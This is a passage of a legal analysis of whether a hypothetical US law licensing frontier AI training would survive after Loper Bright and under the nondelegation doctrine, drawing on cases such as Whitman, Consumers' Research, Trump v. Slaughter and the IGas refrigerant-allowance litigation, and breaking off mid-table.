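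The companies appealed. In *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce*, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, complained that Smith had ignored *Seven County* and assumed that the power to adopt "necessary and appropriate" measures covered the charge. The objection has some force, because Congress had listed three groups that must pay, and a phrase this broad could justify almost any cost. If other courts follow Smith, a general clause like this would give an AI regulator broad discretion.

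The Supreme Court took a stricter view of an express power in *Rutherford v. United States* (2026). Judges can shorten a prison sentence for "extraordinary and compelling" reasons, and Congress told the US Sentencing Commission to describe those reasons. In 2023, the Commission added unusually long sentences to its list. Some prisoners asked for shorter sentences because Congress had since reduced the penalties for their firearms offences, but Congress had chosen not to apply the reductions to people already sentenced. The Court held 6–3 that the resulting disparity could not count as a reason. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026), the majority said it "need not nail down the precise boundaries" of the phrase to reach that conclusion. The dissenters, quoted in Prison Legal News's *SCOTUS Continues to Hack Away at First Step Act*, replied that Congress had told the Commission, "not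 this Court", to define the phrase.

*Rutherford* shows that a court can reject an agency's definition of a term even when the agency has the power to define it. Justice Barrett's majority opinion cited *Loper Bright* on this point, according to the foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright* (2026). The Court could rule that the Commission had gone too far without first deciding exactly what the words meant.

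Other agencies have had mixed results. A federal appeals court struck down the Federal Reserve's 21-cent cap on card swipe fees in October 2026, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) reported, although Congress had told the Federal Reserve to set standards for "reasonable and proportional" fees. In September 2025, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), another appeals court upheld an energy regulator's reading of a law on small power plants, though it no longer had to defer to the regulator. The same court had earlier approved that reading under *Chevron*. The dispute was over whether a solar plant's capacity means the power its panels produce or the power it sends to the grid, a question Kagan had used as an example at the *Relentless* argument.

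The Center for Progressive Reform, a left-leaning research group, studied 83 early rulings under *Loper Bright*. According to figures Ryan Mulvey quotes in a critique for the foundation, judges read the disputed term as giving the agency discretion in only 16 of them. Mulvey, who worked on the fishing companies' brief in *Loper Bright*, objects that the sample is tiny, since nearly 3,000 district court decisions now cite the case. The 83 rulings also cover all kinds of statutory wording, so an agency with express power to define the term should have better odds.

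A general power to make rules may not be enough to let an AI regulator define the terms in its statute. In October 2026, the Court heard *Beaird v. United States*, a case about whether judges must still accept the Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines. Most justices seemed inclined to keep that deference. But Justice Gorsuch asked what "would be left of Loper Bright" if a power to issue guidelines included a power to issue binding interpretations of them, since most agencies can issue guidance. A cautious drafter would therefore name each term the regulator may define.

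### Fine-tuning and a two-country consortium

Suppose Congress wrote a looser version of Statute A:

> The regulator may license frontier training only by an eligible international developer.

Suppose also that the statute sets the threshold for frontier training at 10²⁶ operations but does not explain how to count them. A company wants to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The model is already over the threshold, and fine-tuning it would take only 1% as many operations as the original training. Meanwhile, a joint laboratory set up by the United States and Britain applies for a licence.

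| | Does the company need a licence to fine-tune? | Is the two-country laboratory "international"? | Can a later regulator change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under *Chevron* | The regulator decides | The regulator decides | Yes |
| After *Loper Bright*, terms undefined | A court decides, probably no | A court decides, probably yes | No |
| After *Loper Bright*, express power to define | The regulator decides, within limits | The regulator decides, within limits | Yes, with good reasons |

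Under *Chevron*, the regulator could have counted only the new operations, or added them to the original total. Both readings are reasonable, so a court would probably have accepted either one. The regulator could also have decided that two countries were enough, or that an international developer needed wider membership. An excluded company might have argued that choosing a monopolist was too important for deference, but it would have had less chance of defeating a rule on fine-tuning.

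If the same statute passed today with no definitions, a court would have to find the best reading. Engineers generally regard fine-tuning as a kind of training, which helps the regulator. But if the original operations counted, every company that adapted a large model would need a licence that only the international developer could get. A judge would hesitate to infer such a broad requirement from the statute's silence, especially if unlicensed training were a crime, because courts traditionally resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. A court might be persuaded by tests showing that fine-tuning gives models dangerous new abilities, but it would more likely count only the new operations. If fine-tuning later proved more dangerous than expected, Congress would have to amend the statute.

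The joint laboratory would have a good case, since "international" ordinarily means between nations, and two nations are enough. The regulator's technical expertise would carry little weight on this point. The answer might change if other parts of the statute referred to a worldwide treaty or required the body to admit any country that wanted to join. Winning would make the laboratory eligible, but the regulator could still refuse the licence if the laboratory's security was inadequate.

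Now suppose that Congress had added a sentence:

> The regulator shall by rule define "training" and "international developer" for the purposes of this Act.

The regulator could now include the original operations, exempt small fine-tuning runs, or require an international developer to have at least five member states. It would have to explain its choice and respond to serious objections, such as the cost to companies that adapt existing models. A judge could not overturn the rule just because he or she would have chosen differently. But after *Rutherford*, the regulator could not safely define "training" to include merely using a finished model, or treat an American company with a few foreign shareholders as an "international developer".

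### The risk of asking for discretion

This express power protects the regulator under *Loper Bright*, but it also makes the statute easier to attack under the nondelegation doctrine. Under *Chevron*, Congress could leave a term vague and let the courts infer that it wanted the agency to decide. Now it has to say expressly that the regulator will decide what the ban covers and who is exempt. An excluded company can then argue that Congress has delegated its legislative power without an intelligible principle to guide the regulator.

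*Loper Bright* does not remove that danger. Roberts told courts to respect delegations "subject to constitutional limits", and Sohoni points out that the opinion does not otherwise address nondelegation. Justice Thomas went further, arguing in his separate opinion that if *Chevron* deference were deference to an agency's policy choices, agencies would be using legislative power that belongs to Congress.

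Opponents of broad delegations are already looking for rules to challenge. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation has promoted a database that traces thousands of federal rules, including 2,752 from the EPA, to general grants of power, and suggests that some may now be vulnerable. Kavanaugh may be harder to persuade. *Conservative Justices Wrestle With Distinction Between Presidential and Bureaucratic Authority*, in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, complains that his 2025 concurrence in a nondelegation case revived Kagan's argument for leaving agencies some leeway. If he keeps that view, an express power to define terms is more likely to survive.

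Congress could reduce both risks by granting the power to define and setting limits on it:

> The regulator shall define "international developer" by rule. The definition shall include only bodies that at least [number] states have created by agreement and that no single state controls.

The regulator could still decide what kind of agreement is enough and what other conditions to impose, but Congress would have settled the main features. A condition banning control by a single state might exclude the project that Congress wanted to license, because Forethought's plan gives the United States 52% of the votes. Unless Congress also let the regulator define "controls", a court would decide what that word means.

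## How much choice may Congress leave to the regulator?

An excluded company that challenged the regulator's discretion under the nondelegation doctrine would have few precedents to rely on. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for giving an official too little guidance in only two cases, both in 1935. But three justices wanted to strike down another statute on this ground in 2025, and Statute B, which leaves eligibility to the regulator, would give them another opportunity.

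### From import duties to air pollution

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a unanimous Court that Congress keeps its legislative power if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. The Tariff Act of 1922 set import duties but let the President raise or lower them by up to half, so that a duty would match the difference between the cost of making a product in the United States and in the main competing country. An importer sued after the President raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Act met the test because the President had to compare costs and adjust the duty to fit.

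Both 1935 cases concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. One section let the President ban the interstate shipment of oil pumped in excess of state limits. Congress had not said when he should impose the ban or why, and the Court struck the section down in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*. Another part of the Act let the President approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little to guide him beyond the general aim of economic recovery. Breaking a code was a crime. The Court unanimously struck down that power in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, after a Brooklyn poultry business challenged its conviction.

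*Panama Refining* is a closer precedent for an AI licensing law than the more famous *Schechter*. The President's power in that case covered only one product and one prohibited act, but the Court still held it invalid because Congress gave him no criterion for using it. A statute that bans frontier training and lets the regulator exempt whomever it likes would also lack a criterion.

The Court was much more lenient in later cases. It let one agency break up corporate structures that "unfairly or inequitably" distributed voting power among shareholders, and let others set "just and reasonable" prices.

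In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court considered a Clean Air Act provision telling the EPA to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". The EPA had tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. An appeals court objected that ozone may do some harm at any level above zero, so the EPA had no principle for choosing one limit over another. The appeals court sent the rules back so that the EPA could adopt a narrower reading of its power.

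Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, upheld the statute. He read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and thought that was enough guidance. He added that Congress must give more guidance when it gives an agency more power. It need not tell the EPA how to define "country elevators", which are small grain stores, but it must give substantial guidance on standards that affect the whole national economy. Frontier training belongs near the top of that scale because, although few companies do it, they attract enormous investment and many other businesses depend on their models.

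Scalia also rejected the appeals court's remedy of letting the agency limit its own power. If a statute gives an agency unlimited power, the agency cannot make the statute constitutional by promising to use only part of that power, because choosing which part is itself a legislative decision. An AI regulator with unlimited power to choose licensees could therefore lose in court even if it published strict criteria. A court can sometimes uphold a vague statute by reading it narrowly, but it has to find the limits in what Congress wrote.

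### A charge on phone bills

The most important recent case is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which was about telephone subsidies. In 1934 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make phone service available to all Americans at reasonable charges, a goal now known as universal service. For decades regulators pursued it by letting telephone monopolies charge some customers more so that others could pay less. For example, businesses subsidized households, and city customers subsidized rural ones.

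Congress opened local phone service to competition in 1996 and replaced most of these hidden subsidies with a fund. Telephone companies pay the FCC a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls, and may pass the cost on to their customers. The FCC spends the money on rural networks, discounts for poor households (usually $9.25 a month), and services for schools, libraries and rural hospitals.

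Congress told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the programmes, without setting the percentage or capping the total. Each quarter, a private company that helps run the fund estimates the costs and revenue, and the FCC sets the rate. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC proposed 25.2%. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, asked for 0%, then sued together with a phone company and several consumers. A federal appeals court held the scheme unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3.

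Under the version of the intelligible principle test in Justice Kagan's majority opinion, Congress must make clear "the general policy" that the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The standards Congress sets must also be definite enough for courts and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed them.

The challengers wanted a stricter rule for laws that raise money, one requiring the statute to set a numerical limit. Kagan answered that the Court had already refused to create a special test for taxes in *Hampton* and again in 1989. A numerical rule would also endanger the laws that fund several banking regulators, and it might not limit an agency at all. Under that rule, Congress could let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, because the statute would contain a number, but could not hold the FCC to far less by describing the limit in words.

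Kagan then turned to the statute's wording and read "sufficient" as setting a maximum as well as a minimum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following instructions if he ordered 500 boxes of pizza. She also read the statute as limiting the money to services that are affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers.

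Kagan's discussion of changing technology is especially useful to anyone drafting an AI law. Congress had described universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC would redefine as technology advanced. The challengers said this let the FCC redefine its own task. Kagan thought a provision like this was almost inevitable, since a programme limited to landlines would have become obsolete. She also stressed that the FCC had to apply the same criteria each time.

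Congress could treat the threshold for frontier training in the same way. It might tell the regulator to revise the number of operations every year so that the threshold continued to cover any model capable of, say, designing a biological weapon. The regulator would then be changing the number only for a purpose Congress had set. A power to "adjust" the threshold with no stated purpose would be much harder to defend.

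The ruling upheld the scheme but was less generous to agencies than the vote suggests, because it apparently reduced the FCC's flexibility. The statute says that the FCC "shall consider" whether a service is essential and widely used. For years the FCC had read this to mean that a service need not meet every criterion, but Kagan decided that it must meet them all. If Congress gave an AI regulator a list of factors to consider, a court might uphold the statute by reading each factor as a requirement.

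The majority also declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers. The challengers had made no separate argument against them.

### The stricter test

Justice Gorsuch dissented in *Consumers' Research*, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He considered the charge a tax and said the Court had never before let an agency tax people domestically at a rate Congress had not set. The rate had risen from less than 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025 without any change in the statute. Gorsuch acknowledged that part of the increase came from falling revenue on phone calls, but the fund's annual spending had also nearly doubled after inflation, to about $8.59 billion. Kagan replied that 1998 was a misleading starting point because some of the programmes had barely begun. She said spending had been roughly constant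 since 1999.

Gorsuch also argued that even an absurdly high cap has value. Congress would never authorize a $5 trillion phone tax, he reasoned, because every member would have to explain it to voters.

He said he was applying the existing test, and he agreed with the majority that Congress must give an agency more guidance when it gives it more power. For example, he said an agency needs far more detailed instructions to regulate an entire industry than to design a tax stamp. Much of the dissent depends on the special importance of taxation, so it doesn't settle how the three justices would vote on a licensing law, but this example counts somewhat against Statute B.

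Gorsuch set out the test he would prefer in a dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), which Roberts and Thomas joined. A 2006 law required sex offenders to register and left the Attorney General to specify how the requirement applied to the more than half a million people convicted before the law passed. Kagan, writing for four justices, upheld the law by reading it to require the Attorney General to register those people as soon as feasible. Alito provided the fifth vote but said he would support rethinking the doctrine if a majority wanted to. Kavanaugh did not take part.

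In Gorsuch's account, Congress must itself make the policy decisions when it regulates private conduct. It can then let the executive "fill up the details", or make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds. It can also assign the executive tasks that are not legislative, including many in foreign affairs. He would have courts ask whether Congress specified which facts matter and how to measure them, and above all whether Congress made the policy judgment. Gorsuch thought the 2006 law failed because it let the Attorney General require all, some or none of the earlier offenders to register.

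The main difficulty with this test is telling a policy decision from a detail. Scalia, who was wary of loose delegation, wrote in 1989 that if officials must make some policy judgments, the only argument left is over how many. Gorsuch can answer that a test almost no statute fails protects nothing, and that courts draw difficult lines elsewhere in the separation of powers.

Gorsuch's test has never had a majority, and it looked closer to one in 2019 than it does now. Roberts joined Gorsuch's *Gundy* dissent that year but joined Kagan's opinion in *Consumers' Research* in 2025. Kavanaugh wrote in late 2019 that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration, but he also joined Kagan's opinion. He wrote separately that the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference had substantially eased the broader concerns about delegation.

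### "In the public interest"

Statute B could give the regulator more or less guidance, depending on its wording. The loosest version would be something like this:

> The regulator shall determine by rule who may apply for a licence, as the public interest requires.

The best precedent for leaving the regulator broad choice is *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Congress had told the FCC to license radio stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The FCC decided to refuse licences to stations whose contracts gave a network too much control over them, for example by stopping them from carrying another network's programmes. NBC argued that if "public interest" allowed such rules, the phrase was too vague to be constitutional. The Supreme Court upheld the rules, saying that the purpose and context of the broadcasting law gave the phrase a narrower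 meaning than public welfare in general.

Under Kagan's test, much would depend on the rest of the AI statute. If Congress declared that the ban was meant to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or escaping human control, a court could read "public interest" in light of that purpose. If Congress also listed economic growth, scientific progress and American leadership, as it probably would to win votes, the regulator could justify almost any decision by emphasizing one aim over another. A short statute with no stated purpose would be at serious risk of being struck down, because it would resemble the oil provision in *Panama Refining*.

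In NBC's case, somebody had to ration the airwaves, because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering with each other. Gorsuch said in *Consumers' Research* that the phrase may have a concrete meaning when the government allocates a limited supply of publicly owned airwaves, but he added that the Court had found the same words inadequate for raising revenue. AI companies, by contrast, train models in data centres that they own or rent. One company's training does not stop another's from working, so if the government offered only one licence for frontier training, it would be creating the shortage itself.

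This wording would almost certainly fail the *Gundy* dissent's test, because Congress would have barred most people from training frontier AI but left the regulator to decide who may do it and for what reasons.

### "Consistent with safety and national security"

A second version gives the regulator a purpose:

> The regulator may admit an applicant where its frontier training would be consistent with public safety and national security.

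Supporters of a broad AI law could point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires the regulator to protect health and safety and forbids it to license a reactor that would be "inimical to the common defense and security". Congress left most of the engineering to the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of today's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), an opponent of two reactors planned near Miami argued that the Commission had to consider whether they could withstand an attack from Cuba. The Commission had refused because it considered defence against foreign enemies the military's job, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The court called the Act "virtually unique" in giving an agency such broad responsibility, "free of close prescription in its charter" about how to achieve its goals.

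*Siegel* shows that courts have tolerated a very broad safety law for a dangerous technology. It is weaker evidence that such a law is constitutional, because the court was explaining why it would respect the Commission's choice, not ruling on a nondelegation challenge. The court's description of the law as "virtually unique" also suggests that Congress does not normally legislate like this. Civilian nuclear power began with fuel that the government owned, which makes it more like the airwaves than like a private data centre.

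*Whitman* gives firmer support. If "requisite to protect the public health" is enough guidance for air standards that affect the whole economy, a safety standard for frontier training should be enough too. Companies might object that scientists understand ozone far better than the dangers of a model nobody has trained yet. That is a fair criticism of the regulator's evidence, and a court could consider it when reviewing a particular decision, but it doesn't mean that Congress failed to say what the regulator should aim for.

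The main weakness is the word "may". Scalia read "requisite" as setting both a minimum and a maximum, and Kagan read "sufficient" the same way. "May admit where consistent with safety" limits the regulator in only one direction. The regulator must keep out dangerous applicants but can turn away safe ones for any reason, including dislike of their owners. The original wording of Statute B has the same problem, because a regulator that "shall admit only" safe applicants can comply by admitting just one of them, or none. The Atomic Energy Act leaves the regulator less choice over commercial reactors, because it directs the Commission to issue licences "on a nonexclusive basis" to applicants who meet its conditions.

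A court might fill the gap by reading the statute to forbid refusals that have nothing to do with safety. Congress could also fix it directly:

> The regulator shall admit every applicant whose frontier training would be consistent with public safety and national security, and no other.

But then the regulator could not create a monopoly if two applicants were safe. If Congress wanted to allow that, it would have to say what finding would justify a monopoly.

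Under the *Gundy* dissent's test, the result is uncertain even with that repair. A judge could say that Congress made the policy that nobody may train a model that endangers the public, and left the regulator to find out who would. But no frontier training is perfectly safe, so someone has to decide how much danger to accept in return for new medicines or military strength, and that looks like a policy judgment. Thomas joined the Court in *Whitman* but made a similar point, writing that a decision can be too significant for anyone but the legislature even when the principle guiding it is intelligible.

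The justices might accept a broader delegation if the statute mentions national security. Kavanaugh and Gorsuch both accept wider delegations in foreign affairs, though it is debatable whether licensing a company in California counts as foreign affairs.

### A list of measurable criteria

The strictest version would have Congress write the conditions itself:

> The regulator shall admit every applicant that:
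>
> (a) keeps its models where government testers have tried for at least [number] days to steal them and failed;
>
> (b) can halt any training run within [number] minutes of an order; and
>
> (c) gives inspectors continuous access to its records of computing use.

This easily passes Kagan's test and should also pass the *Gundy* dissent's. Congress would have chosen the rule, and the regulator would only determine whether each applicant met it and fill in details such as how to run the trial. Even Thomas, who thinks only rules made by the legislature can take away what he calls core private rights, would have trouble objecting to a licence that depends on facts Congress selected.

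Much of the limit on the regulator's choice comes from the words "shall" and "every". If the regulator merely "may" admit applicants that pass, the list determines whom it must reject but not how it should choose among the rest. A list of things to "consider" would constrain it even less, at least in Gorsuch's view. He complained in *Consumers' Research* that weighing the FCC's many factors and principles against each other was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

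The cost is that Congress may choose badly. A 30-day test might be demanding in the year Congress writes it and trivial two years later, when attackers have better AI. Developers could also prepare for the three conditions and neglect dangers that Congress did not think of. Congress could reduce the problem by adding a power to update the list:

> The regulator shall raise a figure in this section if testing shows that an applicant could meet it and still lose control of a model or have one stolen.

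This follows the "evolving" provision that Kagan approved. Gorsuch objected to it mainly because he thought Congress had never said which way universal service should evolve. Here the regulator could move the figures only one way, and only after finding a specified fact. It could not add a new condition, so Congress would have to act if the original list missed something important.

### Who controls the regulator?

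Kavanaugh agreed with the majority in *Consumers' Research* but said the case would have been harder if the FCC were an independent agency, meaning one whose leaders the President cannot dismiss at will. He asked which elected official voters could blame if such an agency adopted a bad rule. He proposed that the Court either let Presidents remove the heads of these agencies or apply a stricter nondelegation test to them, perhaps by requiring Congress to approve their rules before they took effect.

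His concern matters for AI because a drafter might well want an independent regulator. A regulator that decides which companies may train the most powerful models would face intense lobbying, and the White House might have favourites. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the usual templates for an AI regulator, with members who could lose their jobs only for good cause.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, that the President may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming any of the grounds that the statute required. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the President must have this power because the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor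 v. United States* (1935), which had upheld the statutory limits on removing FTC members. Courts had at first applied that precedent broadly to other boards and commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

Roberts left a few questions open, including the position of the Federal Reserve and of certain specialized courts. Accounts differ on how far the Court went in its Federal Reserve ruling the same day, *Trump v. Cook*. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) describes a 5–4 decision that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal without cause. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not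 let the official argue her case. An AI regulator could not expect similar treatment under either account, because the argument for the Federal Reserve depends on a tradition going back to the first national banks, and an agency that makes rules and grants licences looks much more like the FTC.

*Slaughter* therefore removes most of Kavanaugh's worry about Statute B, because the President would control the regulator and voters could hold the President responsible. The worry would return if Congress gave the decision to people the President cannot dismiss, such as the international developer's council under Statute D.

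But the same ruling strengthens a different objection, that Congress is delegating too much power. In a concurring opinion in *Slaughter* that no other justice joined, Gorsuch argued that Congress had given the independent agencies so much power partly because it believed Presidents would not control them. Presidents now control those agencies. The power to create new regulatory crimes still exists, he wrote, "but now the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand". He warned that a President could combine the powers of several agencies against a business that was out of favour, and urged the Court to start enforcing the nondelegation doctrine.

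Under the "public interest" version of Statute B, a President who wanted a particular company to have a licence could dismiss the head of the regulator and appoint someone more willing to grant it. The new head would have to go through the rulemaking process and give reasons, but the statute would rule out very few reasons. A list of measurable criteria would make such favouritism much harder, because a court could check whether the company had met them.

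### How the nine justices might vote

The Court has not adopted Gorsuch's approach since *Consumers' Research*, and in *Slaughter* he was still trying to persuade his colleagues to do so. The Court decided the tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by interpreting the statute, so it did not need to rule on whether Congress could have delegated the power to impose tariffs.

Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* lists the same nine justices who decided *Consumers' Research*, and Alito is staying for another term despite retirement rumours, according to ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (2026). The estimates below are based on how the justices have voted and what they have written about delegation. They assume that the statute declares a clear safety purpose, that the second version says "shall admit every applicant", and that a court treats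 the law as ordinary domestic regulation.

| Standard in Statute B | Likely to accept | Could go either way | Likely to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In the public interest" | Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | Roberts, Kavanaugh, Barrett | Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch |
| "Consistent with public safety and national security" | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Alito | Thomas, Gorsuch |
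| Measurable criteria | All nine | | |

The first row is the least certain. Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett all joined an opinion that cited the broadcasting case approvingly, so they might accept "public interest" again. But the universal service law had many specific criteria, and deciding who may work at the frontier of a major industry is a much larger power than that law granted. *Slaughter* might also make Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson more cautious about broad delegations. They dissented because they wanted some agencies to be independent of the President, and the decision ended that independence.

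The second row shows six votes for the statute, one more than it needs. If Congress kept "may admit", Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett would have a reason to hesitate, but they could still uphold the statute by reading it to forbid arbitrary refusals.

Measurable criteria are the safest choice, but they suit a law that admits everyone who qualifies. If three companies and the international developer all met the criteria, the regulator would have to let all four apply. If Congress allowed only one place, the criteria would not determine which of the four should get it. The EPA faced a similar problem when it had to divide a limited supply of refrigerant allowances among competing companies, and one of them took the agency to court.

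## Can a regulator choose between rival firms without a rule from Congress?

The refrigerants in that dispute were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies adopted to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But HFCs trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2020 Congress ordered an 85% cut in the amount companies could make or import, and left the EPA to divide the rest among them. No other recent case comes as close to the choice Statute B would leave to the regulator.

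### How the EPA divided the market

The EPA could not act against HFCs under the 1990 law that phased out the older chemicals. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, explained in a 2017 opinion that the law did not cover HFCs because they do not deplete ozone. Congress then passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 (AIM Act), which forbids anyone to produce or import HFCs without an allowance, a permit for a set quantity in a given year.

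Under the AIM Act's baseline formula, the EPA takes the average yearly quantity of HFCs from 2011 to 2013 and adds small percentages of the 1989 figures for two older families of refrigerants. Congress capped each year's total as a share of that baseline.

| Years | Cap, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% |
| 2024–2028 | 60% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% |
| 2034–2035 | 20% |
| 2036 onwards | 15% |

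Congress also reserved allowances for six uses, including semiconductor manufacturing and some military equipment. These uses accounted for about 2% of the allowances in 2023 and, in the allocation announced in November 2025, 5.9% of those covering imports and domestic supply. For nearly everything else, the Act requires the EPA only to set up "an allowance allocation and trading program in accordance with this section" and does not specify how much each company should get.

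The EPA chose to allocate allowances by market share. It averaged each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, then divided that average by the total of all the companies' averages. A company with 5% of the total received 5% of the general pool. When the cap fell in 2024, the company kept the same percentage, but its quantity shrank by about a third. For 2022 and 2023, the EPA also set aside some allowances for newcomers.

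The agency had considered very different methods, asking for comments on auctions, a fee for each allowance, and priority for small businesses owned by women or minorities. The Act did not expressly rule out any of these.

### The companies that lost

A formula based on past sales favours the firms that were large in the years it covers. IGas, which supplies refrigerant for existing equipment, said its part of the market had grown recently and wanted the EPA to count 2020 as well. The EPA refused because the pandemic had distorted trade that year, and because new figures would upset shares that companies had already planned around.

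Choice Refrigerants, a small Georgia company that makes patented blends of HFCs, lost allowances to a distributor because the distributor had imported HFCs for it and reported them to the EPA. Choice Refrigerants' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) puts the loss at about 30% of what a genuine market-share formula would have given the company. Some would-be newcomers got no allowances at all. According to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Push To Clarify EPA Judicial Challenge Process* (2026), the Court declined to hear the case of one man whom the EPA had refused to treat as a new entrant.

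IGas argued that the EPA had used its power unreasonably. Choice Refrigerants could have made a similar argument about the distributor, but instead it challenged the statute, arguing that Congress had given away legislative power by not deciding who should get the allowances.

### How the court found a rule

Both companies lost in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on August 1, 2025, by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Florence Pan wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel.

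IGas's claim failed because courts rarely second-guess an agency's policy judgments. Pan thought the EPA could reasonably refuse to reward companies for doing well in an abnormal year and did not need a study showing how much the shares would have changed.

Pan addressed the constitutional claim by first working out what the Act required the EPA to do, then asking whether that amounted to an intelligible principle. Congress wanted less production and consumption of HFCs, so the EPA had to make existing producers and importers cut back. Pan called historical market share a "natural way" to divide the allowances for that purpose.

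Pan found more guidance in the 1990 law, which, like the new one, uses baseline years, falling caps and tradable allowances. Two committee chairmen had told a House hearing that the new bill built on the old law, and the EPA had divided the old allowances by market share. Pan concluded that Congress expected the EPA to do the same again. She added that Congress did not need to give much guidance, because dividing a fixed number of allowances within one industry was a "technical issue".

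Choice Refrigerants objected that Congress had expressly incorporated some procedural parts of the older law, but not its rule for dividing allowances. Pan replied that the Act's structure and history showed that Congress had drawn on more of the old law than those parts. The company also warned that the EPA could stop dividing allowances by market share whenever it liked. Pan declined to consider a hypothetical change and said companies could challenge it if the EPA made it.

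That last answer is the weakest part of the opinion. If the Act requires the EPA to allocate allowances by market share, the agency could not switch to an auction for 2029, when the next round begins. If the Act merely permits allocation by market share, the EPA chose the limit itself, which under *Whitman* cannot save the statute. Pan's reasoning suggests that the Act requires it, but she did not say that an auction would be unlawful.

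### The appeal to the Supreme Court

Choice Refrigerants took the case to the Supreme Court in February 2026. It mainly argued that elected politicians have to make the hard choices, including who may stay in a market. The company said Congress had set the total but avoided "picking winners and losers" so that voters would blame the EPA. It also pointed out that the Act did not even tell the EPA to be fair or to serve the public interest.

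Choice Refrigerants also accused the appeals court of writing the missing rule itself. The 1990 law refers to the quantity each company produced in a baseline year, and the AIM Act has no similar wording. The EPA had never said that the Act required it to use market share, and had described its discretion as "considerable". These are good reasons to doubt Pan's reading. But the company conceded that a statute requiring the use of market share would "almost certainly" be constitutional, so Congress might have ended the dispute by adding one sentence.

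The Trump administration defended the Act. This was a little surprising because, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power (Correct)* (2026) pointed out, the President had told agencies in 2025 to look for regulations based on unlawful delegations. The Department of Justice argued in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (2026) that Congress had made the real policy decisions when it chose the chemicals, the caps, the timetable and the reserved uses. It read "in accordance with this section" as an instruction to take account of the market as it stood before the Act. It contrasted this with the much looser powers in the two 1935 cases, and saw no reason to revisit a test the Court had applied only a year earlier.

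Choice Refrigerants' *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2026) stressed the difference between the government's argument and Pan's. An agency can "take account" of the old market and still favour newcomers, which it could not do if it had to allocate everything according to market share. The criticism is fair because, under Kagan's test, courts and the public must be able to tell whether an agency has obeyed Congress, and that is difficult when the agency's lawyers and the court describe the instruction differently.

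The Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, two trade associations on the EPA's side, gave a more practical answer in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026). They stressed that companies can buy and sell allowances. The EPA therefore decides only how many allowances each company starts with, and a company that needs more can buy them from one that needs fewer. The associations also argued that the Act was a poor test case because of its link to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, but the government did not adopt that argument.

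The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on June 22, 2026. *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* (Clark, 2026) describes the order as unexplained. A refusal sets no precedent and does not mean the justices agreed with Pan. Still, four votes are enough to hear a case, so Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch would have needed only one colleague to join them. The appeals court judges also showed little unease. The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA* records that none of them asked for a vote on rehearing the case.

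Pan's decision therefore still binds later panels of the D.C. Circuit. The AIM Act sends challenges like this one to that court alone. If Congress did the same in an AI statute, the regulator would start with a helpful precedent. After the refusal, the president of the group representing Choice Refrigerants said Congress should end the court's exclusive jurisdiction over these challenges.

Another nondelegation petition, *Gregory W. Pheasant v. United States* (2026), asks whether Congress must give an agency more guidance when breaking the agency's rule is a crime. The Court scheduled it for discussion on September 28, 2026. If Congress made unlicensed frontier training a crime, a stricter test for crimes would affect all the model statutes.

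### Would the same reasoning save Statute B?

The table compares the AIM Act with the original "unreasonable risk" wording of Statute B, assuming the regulator uses Statute B to admit a single developer.

| | AIM Act | Statute B | Effect on Statute B |
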